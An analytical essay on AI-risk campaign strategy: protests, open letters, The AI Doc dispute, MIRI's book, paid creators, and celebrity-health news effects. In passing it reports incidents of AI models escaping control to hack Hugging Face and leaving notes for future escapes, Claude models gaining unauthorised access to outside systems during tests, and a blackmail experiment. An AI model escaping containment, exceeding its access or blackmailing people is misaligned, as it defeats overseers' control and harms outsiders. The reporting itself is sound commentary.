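OpenAI's hacking incident gave campaigners an unusually clear example of AI risk. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) appeared the next day. Soares also called it a warning shot and argued for not making the models any smarter, which he thought would probably require international cooperation. By 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) was reporting calls for OpenAI to explain more fully how the attack had happened. A day later, several safety experts told Fortune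 that the models seemed to have reached the level of danger that OpenAI's own policies called "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development. These experts could quote a specific commitment, whereas the 2023 pause letter could quote only a vague remark about independent review.

On 29 July employees of the largest AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to slow development until safety measures could catch up. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) both linked the letter to the incident. Anthropic then revealed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) carried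 a video about why researchers wanted a slowdown, so people reading about Anthropic's disclosure could find the campaigners' argument on the same page.

In August OpenAI said it had paused some AI training for two weeks, its first pause over safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also said that another model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, which would have triggered the pledge anyway. Public pressure from campaigners may have made the pledge harder to ignore, but OpenAI did not credit it.

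Other people drew different lessons from the same attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who took it as proof that safety depends on open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". Delangue had reason to think so, because safety restrictions on one company's model had hampered Hugging Face's defence, and its staff had switched to an open Chinese model. In late August OpenAI organised a letter from more than 100 companies warning about AI-powered hacking. The News International's *OpenAI, Google, 100+ firms warn of AI hacking surge* (2026) pointed out that attackers had used some of the signatories' own AI systems that summer.

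Some people rejected the alarm altogether. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes how its writer was startled by the "vitriol" in the replies after posting on Bluesky that the models had left notes to help with future escapes. Campaigners can cite a real incident to answer the charge that AI risk is science fiction, but this only works with people who believe the company's report of it.

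### A shelved model and a stock market flotation

Campaigners seem to have made much less use of OpenAI's decision that September to shelve a new model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model did not meet the company's standards. There is no known campaign about the decision, although there may have been one. The decision would have been awkward to protest, since the company had done roughly what campaigners ask for. They could still have used it to argue that the public should not have to rely on a company's own tests.

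On 20 October protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a national walkout. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that they wanted better regulation from Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists partners including a nurses' union and Stop the AI Race, and quotes an insider who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent.

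Anthropic's IPO on 19 November prompted two protests with largely different messages. In San Francisco, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that September. Many protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Police arrested four people for blocking the doors.

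In New York, the protest over Anthropic's IPO mainly drew groups concerned with the climate, inequality and public services. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the organiser James Inniss, who called the threat "pension fund-style" rather than "Terminator-Skynet-style", though he allowed that the latter might also be real. Others spoke about hospital staffing, surveillance and jobs. Together they demanded a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for the industry.

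Coverage of the San Francisco demand explained loss of control better than coverage of the New York protest did, because reporters had to define recursive self-improvement for readers to understand the demand. Even the photo report by Malen (2026), in *Photos*, describes recursive self-improvement as a potentially catastrophic runaway process. Someone who read only about the New York protest would have learned more about index funds than about loss of control.

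Company events do not necessarily draw the biggest crowds. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen protesters at the software industry's Dreamforce conference in September. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium two days after the flotation, and that hundreds marched in London on 5 December. Different groups organised these protests in different places, so comparing their turnout is little help in judging whether a company event increases it. In any case, campaigners go to a flotation mainly because reporters will be there.

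### Being ready before the news breaks

Responding quickly to news takes preparation. A campaign needs experts who have agreed to take calls at short notice and who know which questions they can answer. London's Science Media Centre, which is not a campaign group, does something similar for science news in general. It collects comments from researchers within hours and sends them to journalists, as it did for the extinction statement. It includes sceptical comments, which makes its material more useful to reporters than a press release, though campaigners may like it less.

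Preparation also includes checking signatures and drafting answers to obvious objections, as the trouble with the pause letter showed. Campaigners may suddenly have to respond to an event they want no connection to. After someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that both groups were facing questions.

The claim has to fit the event. OpenAI's disclosure supported the claim that a leading company had failed to contain its own models, but it was not evidence that the models hated people or could kill everyone. Words like "first" are risky when facts are still coming in. Delangue called the attack "possibly the first of its kind", but the French campaign group Pause IA left out the "possibly" in its headline, *Pour la première fois, une IA s'est échappée de son confinement* ("For the first time, an AI has escaped its confinement").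 Ten days later Anthropic disclosed intrusions of its own.

Of all the appeals tied to the July disclosures, Pause IA's gave ordinary readers the clearest task. It asked them to write to their member of parliament and provided a tool that found the right name and supplied a draft. Pause IA said this would take two minutes and that a handful of messages was often enough to get a question onto a committee's agenda.

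Campaigners can also use a short-lived dispute to call for legislation. In February 2026 the US Department of War issued an ultimatum in a dispute over an AI company's internal rules. Tegmark responded that people's safety and rights should not depend on such rules and that legislators should put the limits into law. Such a law would apply to every company and remain in force after the dispute ended.

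### The charge that warnings are advertisements

People who warn that a new model may be too powerful to control are also saying that it is very powerful, and a company selling the model may be delighted to have eminent scientists agree. The pause letter's first citation was a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the dangers of language models, but within days they criticized the letter for spreading hype.

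*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) extends the argument to the whole industry. According to the paper, companies and investors make promises about transforming civilisation that are too far in the future to check, and talk of existential risk lets them present a gamble as a moral duty. The paper is a theoretical analysis of industry leaders' statements, so it cannot show how much money such talk attracts. It also does not imply that campaigners with nothing to sell have the same effect.

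Warnings are hardest to separate from marketing when they come from Anthropic. TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026) reported the company's call in June 2026, five months before it sold shares to the public. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) described danger as part of the "selling point" in the company's IPO filing, which warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American companies must disclose serious risks to investors before they sell shares, and a company that left this one out might later be sued. The wording alone therefore cannot show whether Anthropic was boasting or protecting itself.

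The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype in its FAQ. It argued that AI systems were already matching people at many tasks and that no law of nature prevented much more capable ones. It conceded that it might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. This is a reasonable defence of the warning's accuracy, but it does not fully answer the objection, because an accurate warning can still work as advertising.

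Campaigners can reply more convincingly by pointing to what they ask for. A six-month ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 is unlikely to have been meant to promote OpenAI, which would have had to stop work on its next product. This reply is weaker for signatories who were behind their competitors, such as Musk, who had set up his own AI company that same month and stood to gain if his rivals stopped. It also doesn't defend the extinction statement, which Altman could sign without giving anything up. The protesters outside Anthropic went further and used the company's warnings as a reason to restrict it.

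### When the model does no great harm

Tying a warning to a particular model can also make later warnings easier to ignore. Millions of people used GPT-4 and no catastrophe followed, so anyone who remembered only that scientists had panicked about it could conclude that the scientists had been wrong.

The institute replied that the letter asked for a pause on training more powerful systems, not on using GPT-4, and its FAQ said that products already on the market could stay there. That is a fair reading of the text. But companies have since released many models far more powerful than GPT-4, and the worst has not happened with those either. Campaigners can always say that the next model is the dangerous one, but if they keep saying it, listeners may reasonably stop believing them.

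After the Hugging Face attack, Pause IA acknowledged that OpenAI's model had done only minor damage but said that one capable of catastrophe was coming. Wilson often hears that past fears about technology came to nothing, and replies that no law of nature guarantees people will always pull through. Wilson also points to nuclear weapons, where widespread public concern helped to reduce the danger. Both points are sound, but they show only that a run of good luck proves little, and they give no reason to think that a particular model is dangerous.

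A campaigner can avoid some of the difficulty by making a claim about the present whose truth does not depend on a later disaster. In July 2026, for example, experts said that OpenAI's models had apparently crossed the company's own "critical" threshold. Test results could prove them right or wrong even if the models never hurt anyone.

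## The case for keeping warnings apart from other people's events

People with otherwise differing views object to tying AI warnings to films and news stories. Some AI safety researchers think the danger is real and fear that science fiction makes it sound silly. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender think talk of human extinction is unfounded, so in their view an event that spreads it does harm even if the audience understands the argument. Other campaigners want as much publicity as possible but would rather build or pay for their own audience than depend on a film studio's.

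### Terminator pictures

For years, editors illustrated news about AI with stills from the *Terminator* films. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent," said Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research and thought the habit was fading, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, told an interviewer in 2018 that the pictures annoyed people on every side. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that machines will spontaneously turn malicious, which no serious researcher expects. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who writes about AI risk, said on a podcast that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on the problem. Piper argued that people who imagine robots that carry guns and hate humanity will naturally find the worry ridiculous.

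Other scientists disliked the films because they thought there was no such danger. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* quoted Edward Grefenstette of Facebook, who said of all-powerful, uncontrollable AI, "that's not going to happen". Yoshua Bengio thought superintelligent systems were very far off and wanted people to worry about surveillance, inequality and warfare instead. By 2023 Bengio was advising on the pause letter. Researchers' dislike of Terminator pictures is poor evidence that the pictures discredit a sound warning, since some of those researchers thought the warning was wrong.

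Two experts interviewed by the BBC said that pictures of killer robots put them off, as safety researchers fear. Joanna Bryson skips articles with such pictures as if they were adverts, and Neil Lawrence assumes the articles are clickbait. If other experts do the same, the pictures drive away the readers best able to judge a technical warning. But they may attract many more people than they repel, and the BBC's writer ended by asking readers whether they would have clicked on the article without a picture of a killer robot.

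Avoiding films does not guarantee better coverage. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about making AI safe, unconnected to any film. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* praised the letter as even-handed, but complained that CNET had reported it in a panic and that the BBC had got it wrong. Part of the problem is that AI has no obvious appearance, and Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?* points out that the usual substitutes are eerie humanoid robots and mysterious code on a blue background.

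In 2022 a pseudonymous forum writer, skluug, argued that AI safety researchers should stop rejecting comparisons to the *Terminator* films. The researchers worry that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals, which is what the films are about. Skynet, the films' rogue computer network, attacks people because it sees them as a threat and they try to switch it off, not because it hates them. This is close to what researchers mean by instrumental convergence. A researcher who denies any resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious. Skluug thought it would be more honest to accept the comparison and leave out the time travel. Matthew Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*.

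This is a good defence of the films' plot, but someone who sees a photograph of a metal skull above a headline learns nothing about Skynet's reasons. The comparison may work well when a speaker has a minute to explain it, but badly when a picture editor uses it to illustrate an article.

Such images can also draw attention to the wrong uses of AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, American defence officials use popular culture to explain the stakes of military AI. People who imagine a war of Terminators may overlook the duller ways armed forces will use AI, such as processing data and supporting decisions.

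The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, doubted in 2023 that anyone could keep fiction out of the discussion. People judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily, and there are very few past cases of a new technology threatening everyone. The best real comparison Drezner had seen was with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses or bacteria new abilities to study them. Even experts use fiction. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate one of the dangers of AI, according to BBC News' *AI threats*. A television presenter who interviewed one of the worried researchers that week admitted to thinking of Skynet.

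If Drezner is right, a campaigner who never mentions a film will still be talking to people who have seen several, so the choice is between correcting the fictional picture of AI and leaving it alone. But Drezner accepted that fiction primes an audience to interpret events in a particular way. That is a reason to be wary of timing a warning to a new release, when the studio is spending heavily to make its picture of AI as vivid as possible.

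### Years of avoiding publicity

Some early members of the field also preferred to keep quiet because they thought the audience that mattered was the small number of people who might build a dangerous machine. In an online discussion from around 2013, one participant argued that bad arguments from a frightened public would make clever engineers more confident that they could build one safely. Exaggerated fears about genetically modified food had already led many self-described sceptics to see defending genetic engineering as a duty. The same participant pointed out that American regulators had limited mercury pollution, which attracted little partisan attention, but had made much less progress on carbon dioxide, which had become a political battle. Another participant feared an overreaction followed by "a backlash of dismissal", which they thought would be far worse than obscurity. A participant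 who disagreed asked whether companies would have invested in green energy at all if climate change had stayed obscure.

MIRI's staff concentrated on research between 2018 and 2020 and cut back even their contact with allied groups. Wealthy donors had meanwhile spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. MIRI says it changed its strategy in early 2023, and it keeps a list of its media appearances from then on.

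The donors' money helped place people in AI companies, universities and government, but it did little to change public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and effects on human relationships. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI might evade human control, eventually decided that the subject had plenty of research but too few people explaining it.

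The participants who feared a political fight in 2013 were partly right. By 2026, political funding groups backed by Meta and OpenAI were calling campaigners "doomers". Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that policymakers now either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it. But the sides do not match the political parties, since Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have both endorsed a declaration promoted by the Future of Life Institute. The fight might have come even without a publicity campaign, because regulation threatens a great deal of money.

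Some people in the field worry more about honesty than about politics. When a team proposed a documentary on AI risk, one forum commenter said it could be very valuable, but warned that it is easy to mislead and that a misleading film would do slight harm. The commenter particularly disliked campaigners treating deepfakes and global catastrophe as the same problem. A member of the team replied that people worry more about losing their jobs than about the end of the world, so the film would cover both and keep them distinct. Even *Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage*, which urges campaigners to accept every interview they are offered, acknowledges that seeking more coverage can make the message less clear.

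### Critics who reject the warning itself

Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for work on the AI industry's harms and hype, wants the public to talk about "faulty, unreliable systems". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that executives advertise these systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing law. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender similarly said that companies tell people to "look over here" and away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons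 while executives get rich.

Some critics object that a film or a front page lends weight to a forecast they think has almost no evidence behind it. Whether they are right depends on the evidence for the risk itself. They also argue that discussing extinction takes attention away from harms people already suffer, which researchers can test with experiments on audiences.

These critics object to the warning's content, so moving the warning from a film's release to a campaigner's own conference would not satisfy them. They also take part in media events themselves. Democracy Now! used the award as the occasion for its interview with Gebru, and both Gebru and Bender agreed to appear in *The AI Doc*.

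### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

Bender had expected the director, Daniel Roher, to help audiences make sense of competing claims. After the Sundance premiere, *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) called the film "a vehicle for hype". Muldowney and Bender complained that Roher let interviewees make false statements unchallenged, such as that AI can generate images "from scratch", when companies build image generators from enormous collections of other people's pictures. They also found the story misleading because Roher appears to hear from alarmists, then optimists, then new people who can help him decide, but many of the later clips come from interviews the audience has already seen.

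Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Criticizes AI Documentary Featuring Eugenics Promoter* (2026) reported in February that Gebru regretted taking part too. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found that Gebru appears only briefly, without getting to develop an argument. Muldowney and Bender much preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that traces ideas about machine intelligence back to eugenics. Veatch left out technology executives and said, "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices," as quoted in Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?*

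In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review for Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that the film made baseless predictions look like one half of a scientific debate by placing Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Viewers were not told that Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, or that Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, has called for a 20-year pause. The film also presents Tristan Harris as standing between the two camps without disclosing that the Future of Life Institute gave his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. That omission seems the most serious, because the film ends with Harris's call to action.

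Weiss-Blatt also listed three alleged falsehoods, some more convincingly than others. In the film, Ladish discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee, and says the model "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put Claude under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before it did so. Both could be right. Even if nobody trained Claude to blackmail people, viewers who aren't told about the set-up will probably overestimate how readily it does so.

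Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI is memorable but describes the law poorly. As Weiss-Blatt points out, consumer, employment, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to AI. But those laws mostly govern how companies use AI systems, while Leahy was talking about building them.

The remaining item, which is unrelated to extinction, is the journalist Karen Hao's claim in the film that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that Hao had to correct a water figure in a book because it was wrong by a factor of 4,500. In one year, data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. Data centres therefore seem to be a small part of the county's problem, although one town could still have a shortage. The film's critics disagree about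 what its viewers should have learned instead. Bender counts environmental damage among the real harms that talk of extinction hides, whereas Weiss-Blatt treats alarm about water as part of the same panic.

The filmmakers had explained their approach before Techdirt's review appeared. In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, producer Ted Tremper said they had interviewed more than 40 people from many camps on camera, and that he had spoken to over 100 more for background. They deliberately showed Roher being persuaded by one person after another, because that is how most people without technical training encounter AI. Roher told Toronto Life, in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, that an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary", which is his answer to anyone who shares Lennard's complaint about apocalypse and redemption.

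Tremper also offered some evidence that the film improves understanding. His 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, watched it and could then explain how the technology works and where he thought it was going. Understanding is the right thing to measure, but this evidence comes from only one viewer, and his son produced the film.

In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Roher was right not to grill the chief executives, because he lacked the expertise for hard technical questions and a friendly conversation was more likely to get earnest answers. Zvi noted that a leading advocate of faster AI development and a member of MIRI's staff had both praised the film, while its critics disagreed about which side it favoured. The praise suggests that people in both camps felt fairly represented, but it does not rebut Weiss-Blatt's view that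 the camps did not deserve equal treatment.

*The AI Doc* was also partly the campaigners' own event. Another producer, Daniel Kwan, recalled that Harris and Aza Raskin contacted the producers soon after ChatGPT appeared, and that the film grew out of their conversations. Few campaigners will ever have that much access to a film so early. Even so, when an interviewee raised the possibility of a robot uprising, the filmmakers cut to clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, according to techyes' *The ai doc or how i became an apocaloptimist review*.

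### A book launch of MIRI's own

In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI distinguished "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, from "wave" content, which follows the daily news. The staff wanted both, hoping that people who first heard of MIRI through the news would then read something more substantial.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was the most ambitious attempt to publicize AI risk without relying on someone else's event. They announced the book in May 2025, four months before it came out on 16 September, and asked supporters to order early. Advance orders count towards a book's first-week sales, which affect its place on the bestseller lists. Reviews and interviews clustered around the publication date. MIRI later said it had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before. A book launch is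 a news peg, just as a film release is, but Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen the subject and had a whole book in which to explain it. They put longer answers to objections online.

MIRI could not control how people received its book. The title is as alarming as a film poster, and Weiss-Blatt quotes a description of the book as "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". No studio was involved, so the association with science fiction came from the warning itself, much as skluug would have expected. A book launch is also hard to repeat, while films and new models arrive every few months. Six months after publishing the book, MIRI was asking supporters to fill cinemas for *The AI Doc*.

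### Paying for a creator's audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit, had little success building an audience of its own. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that all the videos on the group's YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total since the start of 2025. A single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 projects to make videos and other content about AI safety, and its application form gives a budget of $100,000 a month.

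These figures measure the size of the creators' audiences, not what anyone learned. Many of the viewers were probably regulars who would have watched a video on another subject just as readily. But ControlAI could not reach those people by itself. The creator can also put the explanation in front of everyone who keeps watching, which is a clear advantage over a separate article about a film.

But creators need clicks as much as studios need ticket sales. ControlAI and creators made one video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for a channel called Species, had a flop with one about an Anthropic blackmail experiment. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. Without any film-maker imposing the frame on him,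 he has since moved towards stories about AI taking over the world, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

A creator may also publicly disagree with the sponsor's message. Green told the Inquirer that he took many points of view on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His regular viewers may hear ControlAI's warning in one video and his doubts in another. That may help them understand the debate, but ControlAI was presumably paying to persuade them of the danger.

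Creators may also shift the discussion from extinction to other effects of AI. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required participants to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean either workplace automation or extinction. One participant, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs, and has many viewers in Africa and the African diaspora who might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

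Campaigners who pay creators do not have to work with a scriptwriter's idea of AI, but they still face pressure to be sensational. Paying creators could still be the better option, because a lurid title does less harm if an accurate explanation follows it and people watch long enough to hear it.

### What the disagreement depends on

Some of these disputes are about values, such as how much exaggeration a good cause can excuse. But the advice that each side gives to campaigners also depends on factual questions that researchers can investigate:

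- Does attention produce understanding? Supporters of piggybacking expect a bigger audience to contain more people who learn how the risk arises. Sceptics expect most of that audience to remember the robot.
- Does a sensational frame discredit the message? Piper thought that science fiction had made people dismiss the danger, while skluug thought that denying the resemblance did more damage.
- Do the effects last? If interest fades within weeks, MIRI's "rock" content is worth more than a quick comment on the news, unless the campaigner wants something that a government can decide in those weeks.

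## Does a burst of news leave people better informed?

Public health researchers have studied bursts of news for decades, because when a celebrity announces an illness, they can compare clinic visits, test sales and web searches before and after the announcement. They have asked much less often what people learned from the news.

### Angelina Jolie's announcement

On 14 May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed to avoid cancer. She carried a faulty copy of the BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. About one woman in eight gets the disease, and inherited faults in BRCA1 and a related gene, BRCA2, account for only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. To draw the right lesson, readers had to know that Jolie's risk was about seven times the average woman's and that very few women share it.

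Dina Borzekowski of the University of Maryland and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 American adults within three weeks of the article. According to Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's Preventive Mastectomy Not Linked to Greater Knowledge*, three in four knew about the operation, and nearly half of those could recall the risk Jolie had faced. But fewer than 10 per cent had the information they needed to compare her risk with that of a woman without the faulty gene. People who knew the story understood breast cancer risk no better than people who did not.

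People who knew Jolie's story may have understood the risk from family history less well than people who had missed it. Among respondents with a close relative who had had cancer, 39 per cent of those who knew the story thought their own risk was above average, against 59 per cent of those who didn't. Perhaps Jolie's 87 per cent risk made an ordinary family history seem mild. The survey cannot establish this, because the researchers questioned people only once, and those who had missed such a big story probably differed from the rest in other ways.

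The researchers also marked one answer rather harshly. About half of those who knew the story thought that a woman without a family history of cancer had a lower than average risk, which the researchers counted as wrong. Her risk is in fact slightly lower, because the average includes women with affected relatives. It would still be a mistake to find this reassuring, since most women who develop breast cancer have no close relative with the disease.

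Of the people who knew Jolie's story, 61.2 per cent had learned of it from television news, 21.5 per cent from entertainment news and only 3.4 per cent from her own article. Jolie had urged women with a family history to consult experts and make their own choices, but most people got somebody else's summary. Hawking and his co-authors had the same problem in 2014, when a headline writer presented Siri as the threat, though they had mentioned it only in passing. "Celebrities are not health educators," Borzekowski said in WGBH's *Angelina Didn't Help Educate People About Breast Cancer Risk* (2013), adding that they are good at raising awareness.

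Google searches give some idea of what caught people's attention. Kaleem, Malouff and colleagues (2019) examined searches from 2004 to 2017 in *Google Search Trends in Oncology and the Impact of Celebrity Cancer Awareness*. Searches for "mastectomy" reached their only peak of the period in the week of Jolie's article, but searches for "BRCA1", the gene that explained why she had the operation, hardly changed.

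Some people did go to a good source. On the day Angelina Jolie disclosed her mastectomy, the US National Cancer Institute's fact sheet on preventive mastectomy had 69,000 views, compared with 87 a week earlier. BU School of Public Health's *Angelina Jolie's Mastectomy Disclosure Caused Spike in Online Information-Seeking* (2014) reports that much of the traffic came through links in Jolie's article and in news stories. Views of a fact sheet on genetic testing rose 31-fold, and traffic took about six weeks to return to normal. Nobody tested what these visitors learned, but the institute had written its fact sheets beforehand, so the articles could link readers directly to an explanation.

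### Acting without understanding

In Britain, Jolie's announcement seems to have sent thousands more women to specialist clinics. *The Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Barwell and colleagues, 2014) reports that 21 centres that see women with a family history of breast cancer received 4,847 referrals in June and July 2013, compared with 1,981 in the same months of 2012. Referrals stayed at about double the previous year's level until October and were still 32 per cent higher in November and December.

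New guidance may also have increased referrals. The body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatment had published draft guidance on familial breast cancer that January, and the final version on 26 June made more women eligible for genetic testing. Referrals were already up 17 per cent between January and April. But they jumped in May and June, before the final guidance could have had much effect, and referrals for other cancers did not rise in the six centres that could supply figures. The news about Jolie probably caused most of the summer's increase.

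Doctors feared a rush of the "worried well", healthy people who take up appointments that others need. The best evidence against this comes from the Manchester clinic, where 66.5 per cent of the women referred in 2013 met the criteria for an appointment, compared with 63 per cent in 2012 and 67 per cent in 2011. The extra women there needed specialist advice about as often as those who came in an ordinary year. The other centres supplied no such figures.

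The story taught Americans little about risk, but it sent the right British women to a clinic. Genomics Education Programme's *Genomics and the 'Angelina Jolie effect'*, an NHS article, suggests that family doctors already had clear guidance and applied it consistently. A woman who didn't know what BRCA1 was or how to compare two probabilities could still tell her doctor that her mother and aunt had had cancer, and the doctor could work out whether it mattered.

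American researchers disagree about who responded to Jolie's 2013 article. *Do celebrity endorsements matter* (Desai and Jena, 2016) used insurance claims for 9.5 million women. Doctors ordered 0.71 BRCA tests a day per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before the article and 1.13 in the 15 working days after it, a rise of 0.42. The rate fell by 0.03 over the same weeks of 2012, so the rise adjusted for the time of year was 0.45, or about 64 per cent.

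The share of tested women who then had a mastectomy fell from about 10 per cent in the first four months of the year to 7 per cent in the remaining eight. In Cancer Research UK's *Breast cancer gene testing in the US rose after Angelina Jolie announcement* (2016), one of the charity's information officers took this as a sign that the extra tests had not found more women at high risk. The percentages alone don't show this. If the number of women tested rises from 100 to 164 while the share having surgery falls from 10 to 7 per cent, the number of operations still rises from 10 to 11 or 12. The overall mastectomy rate, which stayed flat at about 7 a month per 100,000 women, is better evidence for the charity's view.

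The fall from 10 to 7 per cent has another weakness, because Desai and Jena counted tested women's operations only if they took place within 60 days of the test. FORCE, an American patients' group, objected in *Angelina Jolie spoke out on BRCA testing* (2017) that many healthy women do not have surgery within months of their result. In *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US* (2018), Liede, Cai and colleagues used the same database but followed women until September 2016. To count only preventive operations, they excluded women from the point at which they developed breast or ovarian cancer. The rate of preventive operations grew by 0.2 per cent a month before Jolie's article and by 0.9 per cent a month after it.

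Several of the researchers worked for the drug company Amgen, but their most interesting result is not favorable to the test. They found no clear change in surgery among women who had already taken it. The increase came among women with no recorded test, which suggests that some copied Jolie's operation without the information that had led her to choose it. Fewer women may have done this than the records suggest, because the researchers counted a woman as untested if she took the test less than a month before surgery. When they also excluded women with very early, non-invasive cancers, the change in the growth rate was no longer statistically significant.

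University of Georgia's *Researchers pinpoint causes for spike in breast cancer genetic testing* suggests another explanation for the rise in testing, the Supreme Court's 2013 decision to strike down the patent on the genes. The ruling came on 13 June, after Desai and Jena's 15-day period had ended, so it can't explain the initial jump, but it may well explain some of the later growth. Even so, most of the women who stood to benefit did not get tested. In one large American health system, 97 per cent of women whose family history made them eligible for the test still had not taken it by 2015.

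Other celebrity illnesses had good and bad effects, depending largely on whether the celebrity's example suited the people who followed it. After the British reality television star Jade Goody fell ill with cervical cancer, more than 400,000 extra women went for screening in England between mid-2008 and mid-2009. According to Evans and colleagues, 82,000 of the extra women aged 25 to 49 had not been tested for at least five years, and only 7,500 had come back too early. The singer Kylie Minogue's breast cancer also led many women to go for screening, but according to a PLOS blog post, they were generally too young to benefit and doctors did not diagnose more cancers. When Nancy Reagan, then America's first lady, chose to have a breast removed in 1987, the operation became more common for six months, even though doctors had been trying to move patients towards less drastic surgery.

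### Charlie Sheen and the home test

On 17 November 2015 the actor Charlie Sheen said on American television that he was HIV-positive. News coverage of HIV had been declining for years. MediaPost's *The Charlie Sheen Effect on Searches* reports that more than 6,500 stories about HIV appeared that day and that Americans made about 2.75 million more Google searches mentioning HIV than expected. They also made about 1.25 million more searches than expected for condoms, symptoms or testing, so many of them wanted practical information.

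Some then bought a test. Sales of OraQuick, a home testing kit, rose by 95 per cent in the week of the disclosure and stayed above normal for four more weeks. In total, people bought 8,225 more kits than expected, about seven times the increase around World AIDS Day, which health organisations plan a year ahead and promote every 1 December.

John Ayers, who led the study of searches, said in HealthDay's *Charlie Sheen's HIV Announcement Sparked Interest in Disease* that this was "potentially the most significant domestic HIV prevention event in the last decade". He may be right, but kit sales were modest compared with the roughly 150,000 Americans who then had HIV without knowing it. Nobody recorded who bought the kits or how many tests were positive. The sales figures also leave out tests at clinics, so the full effect could have been much larger. None of these measures shows whether people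 understood HIV any better, since someone could buy a kit knowing only that Sheen had the virus and that the kit could detect it.

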